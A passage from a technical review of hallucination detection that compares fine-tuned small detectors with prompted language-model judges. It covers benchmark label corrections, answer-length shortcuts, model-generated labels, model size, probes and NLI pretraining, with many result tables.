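| o1 | 72.7% | 85.4% | +12.7 | 85.4% |
| R1-Qwen-2.5, 32 billion | 70.8% | 82.9% | +12.1 | 84.3% |
| R1-Llama-3.3, 70 billion | 69.7% | 81.7% | +12.0 | 81.7% |
| Qwen-2.5, 32 billion | 68.9% | 81.2% | +12.3 | 81.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7% | 79.5% | +11.8 | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.3, 70 billion | 66.9% | 78.1% | +11.2 | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 59.0% | 67.2% | +8.2 | 63.7% |

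Every model improved, but MiniCheck improved least, going from 0.7 points ahead of o1 to 4.2 points behind. Its exact rank means little because it is level with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen and half a point behind R1-Llama.

MiniCheck's fall in rank also depends on which benchmarks are included. On the LLM-AggreFact claims alone, it is still second after the correction, ahead of o1. It drops to fifth overall because a third of ClearFacts comes from Hover and CoverBench, where it does much worse. So the older result, that a specialised model can keep up with prompted general models on ordinary claims, mostly holds with the corrected labels.

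### Did the correction favour language models?

Seo and colleagues looked for wrong labels only where at least one of four screening language models disagreed with the human annotator. If all four models agree with a wrong label, nobody reviews the claim, and MiniCheck is still marked wrong for contradicting the label. When the models contradict a wrong label that MiniCheck agrees with, the claim can reach a reviewer, and a correction raises the models' scores.

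Two safeguards limit the problem. People made the final decision, and they accepted the model's verdict outright in only a third of the cases they reviewed. Seo and colleagues also left the four screening models out of the ranking. Related models stayed in, including o1, which has the same developer as two of the screening models. But Claude and Qwen models gained 10 to 12 points too, and none of the screening models came from those families. The reviewers did read the model's argument before deciding, however, and may have found it persuasive.

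If we treat macro F1 as a rough estimate of the share of correct verdicts, o1's verdicts match over 90% of the 117 corrected labels and MiniCheck's match about three-quarters. The corrections therefore don't just reflect the general models' biases. But MiniCheck isn't a fully independent check, because its training data included examples written by Llama-3.1-405B, one of the four screening models.

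MiniCheck trails o1 by about 67 claims. Correcting a label narrows that gap by two if the new label makes MiniCheck right and o1 wrong. To draw level, MiniCheck would need about 34 such corrections among the 1,405 claims that no one reviewed, or 2.4% of them. This is possible but doesn't seem likely. Seo and colleagues report that preliminary checks found few bad labels among the unreviewed claims.

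The selection has a much larger effect on GrayFacts, where the researchers kept the original labels. o1 scores 9.4% there, far worse than guessing, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scores 13.5%, and MiniCheck comes first with 30.9%. Seo and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks have different conventions for ambiguous cases. A simpler explanation is that a claim could enter GrayFacts only if a language model had rejected its label, so models that reason in similar ways score very low. FaithBench's choice of articles put some of its detectors at a disadvantage in the same way. MiniCheck's first place is therefore not evidence that it handles ambiguity well.

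### Worked examples and harder claims

Seo and colleagues also gave each general model nine worked examples with reasoning, three each for supported, unsupported and contradicted claims. The examples improved 11 of the 12 general models, including the four used for screening. GPT-4o rose from 83.3% to 87.3%, and o1 reached 88.7%, the highest score and 7.5 points above MiniCheck. GPT-4o scored between 86.4% and 87.4% with four other sets of nine examples, so its gain did not depend on the particular set chosen.

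The examples may help by showing the model how strict to be. With them, o1 accepted 60% of the GrayFacts claims whose source gave incomplete or indirect information, down from 87% without them. Chen and colleagues found almost no benefit from three examples that their judge had misjudged, so the number and type of examples probably matter.

The next table splits ClearFacts by source. "All" also includes SciFact. ClearCheck is a detector that Seo and colleagues trained to do better on the hard claims.

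| Macro F1 on ClearFacts | LLM-AggreFact | CoverBench | Hover | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, nine examples | 90.9% | 78.5% | 87.9% | 88.7% |
| o1, no examples | 85.4% | 81.9% | 84.6% | 85.4% |
| ClearCheck, 8 billion | 87.1% | 67.9% | 84.3% | 83.8% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion | 86.7% | 60.0% | 76.8% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion, nine examples | 76.1% | 63.7% | 70.7% | 73.9% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly different ones for MiniCheck and o1 with examples: 82.0% against 85.4% on LLM-AggreFact, 59.3% against 75.1% on CoverBench, and 74.9% against 85.3% on Hover. The main-text figures can't be right for ClearFacts because, unlike the appendix figures, they don't average out to the overall scores. In both versions, MiniCheck trails o1 by a few points on ordinary claims, 10 or 11 on Hover, and 16 to 18 on CoverBench.

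On CoverBench, MiniCheck scores not far above the 50% or so expected from guessing. Even the 8-billion-parameter Llama does better when given nine examples, though it scores ten points lower than MiniCheck on the LLM-AggreFact claims. Fine-tuning made MiniCheck good at the kind of claim it trained on but helped little with tables and long chains of evidence.

### Training for several steps of reasoning

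ClearCheck tests whether better training data can close that gap. A language model takes a fact from a Wikipedia article, writes a question about it, and answers the question from another article. For the fact "Computers can execute programs", for instance, the question is what a computer program is, and the answer comes from the article on programs. Repeating this produces a list of linked facts, each with its supporting documents, and the language model writes a claim that combines them. Leaving out some of the documents or changing a detail makes the claim unsupported.

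Seo and colleagues made ClearCheck by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama on 25,200 of these examples and 57,000 from ANLI. According to the main text, adding the new examples to ANLI raised the model's score from 58.5% to 66.0% on CoverBench and from 75.6% to 81.0% on Hover. Its score on the easier claims did not fall. ClearCheck came within four to five points of few-shot o1 on Hover but was about ten points behind on CoverBench. Hover's claims are about Wikipedia articles, like ClearCheck's training examples, whereas CoverBench includes formats that the training set hardly covers.

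ClearCheck scores 83.8% whether it answers directly or writes out its reasoning first. Learning to write the reasoning still helped, since a version trained only to give direct answers scored 80.9%. With the same base model as MiniCheck, ClearCheck's training data gave 82.8% against MiniCheck's 81.2%, so most of the improvement on MiniCheck's weak spots came from the training rather than a newer network. However, ClearCheck has 8 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the larger LettuceDetect, and nobody has shown that an encoder of LettuceDetect's size could learn the same thing.

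### Answers that give themselves away

Faults other than wrong labels can decide a comparison. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on HaluBench using only weighted counts of words and word pairs in the answer, without the question or the source. Its AUROC was 0.84.

Most of HaluBench comes from HaluEval, where correct answers are usually short names and hallucinated ones are long sentences. On the HaluEval part, a classifier that uses only the number of words in the answer has an AUROC of 0.97. Volodichev and colleagues removed answers until supported and hallucinated ones had the same lengths, which left 1,108 of the 10,000 HaluEval answers. On the filtered HaluBench, the word-count classifier's AUROC fell to 0.66.

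This kind of clue helps a detector trained on the benchmark, which can learn to label long answers as wrong, but not a judge prompted without examples. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on each of three benchmarks and compared it with a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On HaluEval, the fine-tuned model had an F1 of 99.6%, compared with 82.5% for Claude. The gap was smaller on RAGTruth's questions, where models made the errors without being prompted to: the fine-tuned model scored 67.1% and Claude 61.7%.

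RAGTruth also contains clues. The answer-only classifier has an AUROC of 0.73 on its questions, partly because hallucinated answers are longer there too. The link may be real, since a longer answer has more places to go wrong, but a detector that relies on length doesn't check the answer against the source.

### Labels written by a language model

Several benchmarks save money by having a language model write the labels. GPT-4-turbo labelled the answers for both *RAGBench* (2024) and Belyi and colleagues. Both projects had it relabel the cases where its labels conflicted, which left fewer than 2% unresolved. That procedure can't find a mistake that GPT-4-turbo makes consistently.

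Chen and colleagues measured how much such labels can distort a result. They had people label a new test set, then had a language model label the same answers using the prompt they wrote for the judge. The two sets of labels agreed on 74.9% of the answers.

| F1 | Human labels | Language model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge with three examples | 69.2% | 92.9% |
| Fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model | 66.3% | 70.8% |

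The judge's lead grows from 3 points to 22, although neither detector's verdicts changed. This is close to the worst case, because the labels come from the same prompt that the judge uses. A small model that learned from the labelling model could gain in the same way.

Bad labels did much less damage in training. The fine-tuned model scored 64.3% when trained on the language model's labels and 66.3% when trained on human ones. A developer can therefore train on cheap model-generated labels with little loss in performance, but needs human labels to measure how well the detector works.

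### RAGTruth, labelled again

Human annotators make mistakes too, and the most common one is to miss an error. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), people reviewed errors suggested by a language model in a dataset that annotators had already corrected, which raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers checked a small sample of 108 phrases that people had marked and judged only 45.3% of the markings correct, about the same as for language models.

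RAGTruth has the same problem. Blue Guardrails re-annotated 408 of its summaries and answers to questions in *ragtruth-plus-plus*, and the number of marked phrases rose from 86 to 865, according to *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Yu and colleagues then rechecked the labels of 2,675 RAGTruth test answers. A language model's judgments differed from the original labels on 1,546 of them, and two of the researchers reviewed each of those. They found 1.68 times as many hallucinations as the original annotators had. They kept the original labels for the remaining answers after checking 70 and finding more than 98% correctly labeled.

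Some label changes do not correct mistakes. Niu and colleagues used a strict rule, under which writing that a restaurant has no outdoor seating is a hallucination if its record gives no value for outdoor seating. Equally careful reviewers with a different rule would produce different labels.

Yu and colleagues tested LettuceDetect, Vectara's HHEM and their own method on both sets. In their method, GPT-4o mini splits the answer into claims and checks each one against overlapping parts of the source, then against the whole source.

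| Whole answers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *408 answers, Blue Guardrails' labels* | | | |
| GPT-4o mini, claim by claim | 84.5% | 71.8% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, one prompt | 86.1% | 63.0% | 72.7% |
| HHEM | 100% | 26.9% | 42.4% |
| LettuceDetect | 92.1% | 23.3% | 37.1% |
| *2,675 answers, labels of Yu and colleagues* | | | |
| GPT-4o mini, claim by claim | 78.1% | 92.0% | 84.5% |
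| HHEM | 89.4% | 60.8% | 72.4% |
| LettuceDetect | 90.7% | 54.5% | 68.1% |

Correcting the labels helps the prompted models a great deal. LettuceDetect matched a 2026 general model on the original labels, but on the corrected ones it loses to a cheap 2024 model, even when that model uses a single prompt. LettuceDetect was trained on the original annotations, so it learned to miss the kinds of errors the annotators missed. Nearly everything it does flag is hallucinated according to the corrected labels. The larger LettuceDetect had a precision of 80.4% on the original labels, so many of its apparent false alarms may have been errors that the annotators missed.

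However, F1 exaggerates the difference. If the figure of 1.68 refers to answers, about 59% of the answers in the larger set are hallucinated, and flagging every answer would score an F1 of 74%, higher than LettuceDetect or HHEM. The claim-by-claim method wrongly flags about 37% of the supported answers, and LettuceDetect about 8%. Their balanced accuracies are roughly 78% and 73%, a gap of 5 points, compared with 16 points in F1.

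The settings also favoured the new method. HHEM used its standard threshold of 0.5 and raised no false alarms on the smaller set, so a lower threshold would probably have caught more hallucinations while adding few false alarms. Yu and colleagues compared six ways of dividing the source for their own method on the larger test set itself, and their main results use the one that scored best. Nobody has retrained LettuceDetect on the new labels, which would show whether its weakness comes from the encoder or from its training data.

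### TRIVIA+ and longer sources

Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+, the test set with the human labels described above, to avoid several of these problems. It has 3,224 answers to questions about web pages, medical documents and Wikipedia. Three language models wrote the answers without being told to make mistakes. The median source has 2,800 characters, and the longest has 94,000. To find more hallucinations, the researchers chose questions where the largest model's answer shared few words with the reference answer.

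Even trained annotators were individually correct only about 77% of the time, so each sentence got two to six votes. When two annotators agreed, they were correct 89% of the time.

On TRIVIA+, the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher F1 than the fine-tuned Mistral (69.4% vs. 66.3%), although Mistral had scored higher on RAGTruth's questions. Claude did better even though it gave only yes-or-no answers, while Mistral had been trained on TRIVIA+ and used a threshold chosen to maximise its F1.

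The fine-tuned model lost to Claude because of long sources. On sources under 1,000 characters, it was slightly ahead, at 72.5% against 71.2%. On those over 5,000 characters, it fell to 50.4% and Claude to 62.1%. Long documents and claims with several steps, two of the difficulties covered in this section, therefore favour the prompted model, and most of the older benchmarks contain little of either.

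### Rules for a fair comparison

Published comparisons of small detectors and prompted models are unfair in different ways, and the flaws don't all favor the same side. A fair test would do the following.

- Review the labels wherever any detector in the test disagrees with them, including the small one, and review a random sample of the rest. Reviewers should decide before they see a detector's reasoning.
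- Report the score of a classifier that sees only the answer, and of a rule that flags everything.
- Use human labels for the test, or at least labels from a model unrelated to any of the detectors.
- State what each detector trained on, and keep answers about the same source out of both training and test sets.
- Choose prompts and thresholds for every detector on separate answers, and report AUROC as well as F1.
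- Give separate scores for claims that need several pieces of evidence and for long sources.

The fourth rule is easy to break by accident. Volodichev and colleagues tested HHEM on RAGTruth and noted that HHEM's developer had not disclosed its training data. According to Tamber and colleagues, that data included RAGTruth's training set.

In other respects, the comparison by Volodichev and colleagues follows these rules most closely. They chose a threshold for each detector on validation data and tried four prompts for each judge, some with eight labelled examples. They also trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal states as input without changing the model. The table gives F1, with AUROC in brackets.

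| Detector | RAGTruth questions | HaluBench, filtered | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion, prompted | 62.3% (0.909) | 75.5% (0.859) | 65.5% (0.786) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, prompted | 43.9% (0.769) | 72.4% (0.799) | 63.1% (0.753) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with a probe | 56.6% (0.875) | 77.6% (0.877) | 67.4% (0.820) |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion | 57.8% (0.881) | 71.7% (0.822) | 61.6% (0.751) |
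| HHEM, 110 million | 56.3% (0.852) | 66.3% (0.703) | 60.4% (0.726) |
| Words of the answer only | 39.0% (0.726) | 64.2% (0.663) | 52.9% (0.658) |

The best of nine prompted judges, with 9 billion parameters, beats both ready-made detectors on all three tests. On the filtered HaluBench, HHEM barely beats a classifier that never sees the source. The probe beats the judge on two tests, but it was trained on examples from each benchmark, while the judge saw eight at most. The ranking also depends on the measure. On RAGTruth's questions, a probe on a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters has a slightly higher F1 than the judge (63.7% against 62.3%) but a lower AUROC (0.871 against 0.909). All nine judges have between 4 and 9 billion parameters, so even this comparison leaves out the large models that a small detector would replace.

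## How much do model size and pre-training matter?

A large general model differs from a fine-tuned RoBERTa in four ways: it has many more parameters, processes text from left to right, was pre-trained on more text, and was not trained specifically to detect hallucinations. Any of these could explain a difference in their scores. To isolate one, researchers need to compare two detectors that differ only in that respect. Few published comparisons meet this condition exactly, but several come close.

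### Larger versions of the same model

Abbes and colleagues fine-tuned several sizes of the same models to decide whether a source can answer a question or is relevant to a query.

| Accuracy after fine-tuning | SQuAD 2.0 | NewsQA | TREC-COVID | Touché | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 64.1% | 85.7% | 72.9% | 77.6% | 75.1% |
| BERT-large | 68.8% | 86.1% | 62.8% | 79.6% | 74.3% |
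| RoBERTa-base | 75.8% | 85.8% | 73.6% | 79.3% | 78.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.2% | 88.5% | 75.7% | 79.2% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 56.8% | 84.0% | 50.2% | 48.5% | 59.9% |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 82.2% | 86.4% | 74.2% | 82.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 91.1% | 92.3% | 75.5% | 86.1% | 86.3% |

RoBERTa-large has 355 million parameters, nearly three times as many as RoBERTa-base. It outscored the smaller model by 14.4 points on SQuAD 2.0, but by only 2.7 on NewsQA and 2.1 on TREC-COVID, and it gained nothing on Touché. Spotting the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 takes a close reading of the passage, which may be why the larger model helped so much there. The average gain is 4.8 points, although the paper's text gives it as 12 to 15, which doesn't match its own results. BERT-large beat BERT-base on three datasets but scored ten points lower on TREC-COVID, so its average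 was slightly lower.

Increasing the size of the Llama model from 3 to 8 billion parameters added five points. The 1-billion-parameter version scored about 50% on two datasets where RoBERTa-base, with an eighth of the parameters, scored 73.6% and 79.3%. Its low scores seem more likely to come from failed training than from its size.

A larger model also doesn't make up for unsuitable training examples. *MiniCheck* includes results for T5-NLI-Mixed, an older 11-billion-parameter detector trained on NLI examples. The table gives balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, first with the standard threshold and then with a threshold tuned for each dataset.

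| Detector | Parameters | Fine-tuning examples | Standard threshold | Tuned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-NLI-Mixed | 11 billion | 1.7 million | 61.0% | 62.9% |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | 355 million | 4.7 million, then 14,000 | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| MiniCheck (DeBERTa) | 355 million | 35,000 | 72.6% | 73.8% |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 770 million | 35,000 | 74.7% | 75.1% |
| Flan-T5, NLI examples only | 770 million | 21,000 | 59.9% | 69.1% |

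T5-NLI-Mixed is 31 times the size of the RoBERTa version of MiniCheck and scores almost 12 points lower. The RoBERTa version was trained on more examples in total than T5-NLI-Mixed, because it started from AlignScore, but the DeBERTa version did equally well with about a fiftieth as many examples as T5-NLI-Mixed. Tuning the thresholds barely improves T5-NLI-Mixed's score.

Thresholds matter much more in the last two rows, which use the same network. Adding MiniCheck's 14,000 synthetic examples to the NLI examples raised the score by 14.8 points at the standard threshold, but by only 6.0 points once both versions had tuned thresholds. So more than half of the gain at the standard threshold came from scores that fit that threshold better, and the rest came from distinguishing supported claims from unsupported ones more accurately.

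The Flan-T5 version of MiniCheck beats the DeBERTa version by about two points when both are trained on the same examples. *MiniCheck* attributes the gap to model size, although the two networks also differ in architecture and pre-training.

### Size matters less after training for the task

The cleanest size comparison comes from a related task, finding errors in solutions to maths problems, where there is no source text to check against. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* trains four Qwen3 models in the same way for this task. The first two columns of scores give the F1 for identifying incorrect tokens in faulty solutions to Math-500, a standard set of problems. The last column gives the share of tokens in correct solutions that the trained detector wrongly flags.

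| Qwen3 model | Prompted | Trained | Wrongly flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.9% | 63.6% | 5.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 24.0% | 64.4% | 1.9% |
| 4 billion | 42.2% | 64.6% | 1.9% |
| 8 billion | 49.5% | 64.6% | 1.3% |

Without training, the largest model scores five times as high as the smallest, but training narrows the gap to one point. Once trained, the smallest model also beats QwQ, a prompted reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, which scores 55.1%.

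Size still has some effect. The smallest trained detector raises four times as many false alarms as the largest, and on two harder sets of problems the largest leads by 3.5 and 4.5 points in F1. The training labels may also make the difference look smaller than it is, because four language models produced them and a larger detector can't gain much by reproducing the errors in those labels more closely.

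### The same model, prompted and probed

Volodichev and colleagues made a similar comparison with source texts, and theirs is the most direct test of what task training adds. They used the same four sizes of Qwen3 without changing the models' parameters. They used each model both as a prompted judge and as the basis for a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal states.

To use a probe, the program gives Qwen3 the source, the question and a finished answer. The model processes this text once and generates no text, so it doesn't matter which model wrote the answer. The program then collects three kinds of numbers.

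- Hidden states are the lists of numbers that represent each answer token inside the model. The program takes them from a middle layer, calculates their mean and standard deviation over the answer, and compresses the result to 64 numbers.
- Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the representation of the current one. They add up to 1, and each layer has many sets of them, called heads.
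- Next-token probabilities measure how likely the model itself would have been to write the answer's words. The program keeps nine summary numbers.

One way to summarise attention is effective support, 1 / Σp², where p is the weight on each earlier token. If a token divides its attention equally among four others, the sum is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, so the effective support is 4. The effective support is close to 1 if nearly all the weight is on one token. The researchers tried a small set of seven such measures from a few heads. They also tried a larger set, compressed to 64 numbers, that covers how much attention the most-attended tokens receive in every head.

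The most intuitive measure is the share of an answer token's attention that goes to the source and question, since the model might attend less to them when it invents a detail. A ratio based on this share was one of 22 candidates for the small set, but the selection procedure dropped it.

The probe itself is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input x by a learned weight w, adds them up with a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

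p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)).

The version of the probe that combines hidden states with the larger attention set has 128 inputs, so its final classifier has only 129 parameters. It was trained on 2,263 to 4,206 labelled answers, depending on the benchmark, while the judges' prompts contained at most eight worked examples. The table compares this probe's AUROC with that of the same model prompted as a judge.

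| Qwen3 model | RAGTruth questions, prompted | With probe | HaluBench (filtered), prompted | With probe | TRIVIA+, prompted | With probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.469 | 0.866 | 0.473 | 0.814 | 0.495 | 0.796 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.857 | 0.510 | 0.846 | 0.433 | 0.792 |
| 4 billion | 0.769 | 0.875 | 0.799 | 0.877 | 0.753 | 0.820 |
| 8 billion | 0.814 | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.881 | 0.752 | 0.824 |

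The probe beats the judge in all 12 cases, on F1 as well. The two smallest models do no better than guessing as judges, but probes on them do well. On RAGTruth's questions, increasing model size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raises the judge's AUROC by 0.345 and the probe's by 0.008. A small model apparently represents much of the information needed to detect a hallucination but can't use it to answer a prompt correctly.

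A probe also learns from labelled examples which kinds of wording go with hallucinations in a particular benchmark, and this may explain some of its success. Even a classifier that never sees the source has an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.73 on these tests. The probes in the table score well above that, so wording alone doesn't explain their results.

Most of the performance comes from hidden states, which alone give an AUROC of 0.846 on HaluBench with the 4-billion-parameter model. Adding the larger set of attention measures raises it to 0.877. Across the 12 combinations of benchmark and model, adding attention measures significantly improved F1 in six and never significantly lowered it.

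### Can a probe beat a larger judge?

Volodichev and colleagues tested nine prompted judges, and the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 was the strongest on every benchmark. The table compares it with their best probe.

| F1 | Best judge | Best probe result | Probe's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth questions | 0.623 | 0.637 | 0.6 billion |
| HaluBench, filtered | 0.755 | 0.791 | 8 billion |
| TRIVIA+ | 0.655 | 0.674 | 4 billion |

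The RAGTruth result is weak evidence that a probe can beat the judge. The researchers tested nine sets of inputs with four models on each benchmark, and only one of the 36 combinations beats the judge on RAGTruth's questions. Picking the highest of 36 scores on the test set favours a combination that did well by chance. The test set has 160 hallucinated answers from 150 questions, so a lead of 0.014 amounts to a handful of verdicts. The judge also has a higher AUROC on RAGTruth than any of the probes.

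The other two wins are more believable. On each benchmark, five of the 36 results beat the judge, all from the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, and the combination of hidden states and the larger attention set beats it with both sizes. But the researchers didn't test whether the differences from the judge were statistically significant. The judges had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first, and none was a frontier model.

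Kovács and colleagues compared a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter generator with two much larger prompted judges, of 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, on finding invented or wrong details in code. The fine-tuned model had an F1 of 0.60 for marking the unsupported characters, while the better of the two prompted models reached at most 0.22.

This gap probably exaggerates the difference in ability, partly because the same program inserted the errors in the training and test sets, though the test code came from different repositories. The scoring also penalises a judge that finds the error but quotes too much, whereas a fine-tuned detector learns how much to mark. If the wrong name is 15 characters long and the judge quotes a 60-character line, its precision is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.40, even with perfect recall. Fine-tuning on other material did not help. The larger LettuceDetect model, trained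 on RAGTruth, scored only 0.17.

### Encoders and generators trained on the same text

In most comparisons of encoders with generators, the models differ in more than architecture, because they come from different developers and learned from different text. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) removed those other differences by building the Ettin models, some of which *TinyLettuce* uses. They trained an encoder and a generator at each of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same text, up to 2 trillion tokens. The two models at each size have the same number and width of layers, but the encoder learned by filling in hidden tokens and the generator by predicting the next token.

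After fine-tuning, an encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2% on MNLI, a standard natural language inference (NLI) dataset, while a generator with 400 million scored 88.2%. In general, an encoder did better than the next larger generator.

One likely reason is that a generator reading a source followed by a claim has to represent the source before it reaches the claim, while an encoder can adjust its representation of every word in the source based on the claim.

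Developers sometimes try to get the same benefit by converting a generator into an encoder. Weller and colleagues trained their generators on up to 50 billion more tokens with the encoder's objective, but their MNLI scores stayed about the same. A 400-million-parameter encoder still beat a converted generator with 1 billion parameters.

MNLI is only a stand-in for hallucination detection, because its premises are much shorter than the documents or search results a detector has to read. The largest Ettin model also has only 1 billion parameters. Still, the results of Abbes and colleagues fit the same pattern. Fine-tuned RoBERTa-large scores two points higher on average than a fine-tuned Llama with eight times as many parameters, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama beats RoBERTa-large by three. An encoder can therefore match a generator several times its size, but a large enough generator can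 outperform it. Since developers rarely build encoders with more than about a billion parameters, anyone who wants a bigger detector usually has to use a generator.

The Ettin results also show which abilities improve with model size. The table lists the encoders' MNLI scores next to the generators' scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that the models answered from memory.

| Parameters | Encoder, MNLI | Generator, TriviaQA |
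|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5% | 2.6% |
| 32 million | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| 68 million | 87.0% | 5.6% |
| 150 million | 89.2% | 11.2% |
| 400 million | 91.3% | 18.3% |
| 1 billion | 91.8% | 29.3% |

Going from 400 million to 1 billion parameters adds half a point on MNLI but 11 points on TriviaQA. A fairly small network seems to be enough for judging whether one short text follows from another, but not for remembering facts.

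### Does it help to start from NLI?

General pre-training can matter as much as size. BERT and RoBERTa have nearly the same architecture, but RoBERTa's developers improved the training data and objective. Abbes and colleagues found that RoBERTa scored higher than BERT by an average of 3.5 points for the smaller versions and 9.1 points for the larger ones. On SQuAD 2.0, RoBERTa-base scored seven points higher than even BERT-large.

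Many developers train the encoder on NLI before they fine-tune it on hallucinations. The best-known results for this approach come from SciHal 2025, a competition in which nine teams checked claims from a scientific research assistant against the abstracts it cited. The three labels (supported, contradicted and unverifiable) correspond to those of NLI.

*Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry, which takes a majority vote of three encoders. *From RAG to Reality* (Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov, 2025) describes the fourth-place entry, a DeBERTa encoder that had already been trained on about 885,000 NLI pairs. The table gives weighted F1, which is the average of the three labels' F1 scores, weighted by how common each label is.

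| Detector | Tested by | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| *Fine-tuned for the task* | | |
| Three encoders, majority vote | Schopf and colleagues | 0.60 |
| DeBERTa-large, after NLI | Galimzianova and colleagues | 0.58 |
| DeBERTa-large, after NLI | Schopf and colleagues | 0.57 |
| ModernBERT-large, after NLI | Both teams | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | Schopf and colleagues | 0.50 |
| *Prompted* | | |
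| DeepSeek-R1 | Schopf and colleagues | 0.49 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, six examples | Galimzianova and colleagues | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o, majority of ten runs | Schopf and colleagues | 0.43 |

The encoders clearly beat much larger prompted models, but the test set was unfavourable to language models. It contains only claims on which a human expert and the organisers' language-model detector had disagreed, so, as with FaithBench, other language models that make similar mistakes will score badly.

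The labels were also inconsistent. Schopf and colleagues found that when the source lacked some of the claim's content, annotators sometimes labeled one case "contradicted" and a nearly identical one "unverifiable". The prompted models followed the definitions in their instructions and usually chose "unverifiable" in these cases, while the fine-tuned models could learn the annotators' habits from the training data.

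The encoder's lead doesn't depend entirely on this selection. Galimzianova and colleagues also tested DeBERTa on 360 claims from the training data, which included cases where the expert and the organisers' detector had agreed. DeBERTa misclassified 24% of them, compared with 43% for Qwen3 on a similar set.

Schopf and colleagues credit NLI training for the encoders' lead over the fine-tuned Llama, which had none. But Llama also has a different architecture, and they trained it to write a justification before each label. Every encoder that either team tested had NLI training, so we can't tell from the competition how well one would have done without it. NLI training didn't guarantee success, since SciBERT, an encoder pre-trained on scientific papers, had it and scored only 0.35.

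The usual baseline also doesn't show whether NLI training helps a fine-tuned detector. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares a fine-tuned DeBERTa with the same NLI model before fine-tuning, which measures what task training adds to NLI training. To measure what NLI training adds, it would also need to fine-tune the same encoder without the NLI stage.

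The detector in *LettuceDetect* did well on RAGTruth without NLI training, but it had about 15,000 training answers, while the SciHal teams had fewer than 3,600 training claims. NLI training probably helps most when the task has few labelled examples, because the encoder then has less opportunity to learn how to compare two texts.

### When outside knowledge helps and when it misleads

A detector should judge an answer by its source alone, but doing so requires knowledge that the source doesn't contain. The detector may need to know that two names refer to the same thing, such as the Red Devils and Manchester United. It may also have to convert units, add numbers or work out which column of a table a figure belongs to.

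Volodichev and colleagues' strictest prompt includes examples of this kind. In one source, a team scores 10 points in the first half and 21 in the second, so an answer of 24 for the whole game counts as a hallucination. In another, a bridge is 503 metres long, and "about half a kilometer" is acceptable. The prompt also forbids outside knowledge, but the ban evidently covers facts about the world, not arithmetic or the meaning of words.

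Broad pre-training supplies much of this ability. Weller and colleagues' models were trained on large amounts of code, mathematics, scientific papers and ordinary web pages. The smallest model was trained on the same mixture as the largest, so a small encoder can have broad pre-training too, though the TriviaQA scores suggest that it retains fewer facts. This may be one reason MiniCheck did so much worse than o1 on claims about financial tables and JSON data, but MiniCheck's training examples also contained little of that material.

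A judge can make mistakes when it relies on knowledge from pre-training instead of the source. Suppose a source describes Marie Curie's childhood in Warsaw, and the answer adds that she later won two Nobel Prizes. The judge may accept this addition because it is true, even though the source doesn't support it. A judge may also reject a correct answer when the source is newer than the model, for example when a company's notice names a chief executive who started last month and the model learned the name of the previous one. This risk arises with company policies, recent events and fiction, because the source can legitimately differ from what the model learned.

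Three of Volodichev and colleagues' four prompts explicitly tell the judge not to use outside knowledge. The strictest adds that a well-known fact still counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't support it. Their best judge, Qwen3.5, did best with a strict prompt, but Gemma, the runner-up on RAGTruth's questions, did best with the one prompt that doesn't include that instruction.

A ban can also make a judge too literal. Some claims in SciHal followed from the abstracts by a short inference. Schopf and colleagues found that the prompted models often labeled these claims unverifiable because they weren't explicit in the abstracts.

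None of these studies measures how often outside knowledge changes a verdict. A simple experiment would be to take a source and an answer it supports, and replace a well-known fact in both, for instance by making Lyon the capital of France. The source would still support the answer, so any judge that changed its verdict would be relying on outside knowledge about France.

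## How much does training data from the same domain matter?

A company that wants to check answers about its own contracts or accounts can use a detector trained on public data, or it can label examples from its own documents and train on those too. The extra work is worthwhile only if detectors do noticeably worse on unfamiliar material. To test this, Belyi and colleagues trained two versions of Luna, one on all five domains in their collection and the other on only part of the general-knowledge and biomedical examples. The table gives AUROC on the three domains missing from the second version's training data.

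| | Customer support | Finance | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, trained on all five domains | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Luna, without these three domains | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5, ensemble with reasoning | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5, single prompt | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
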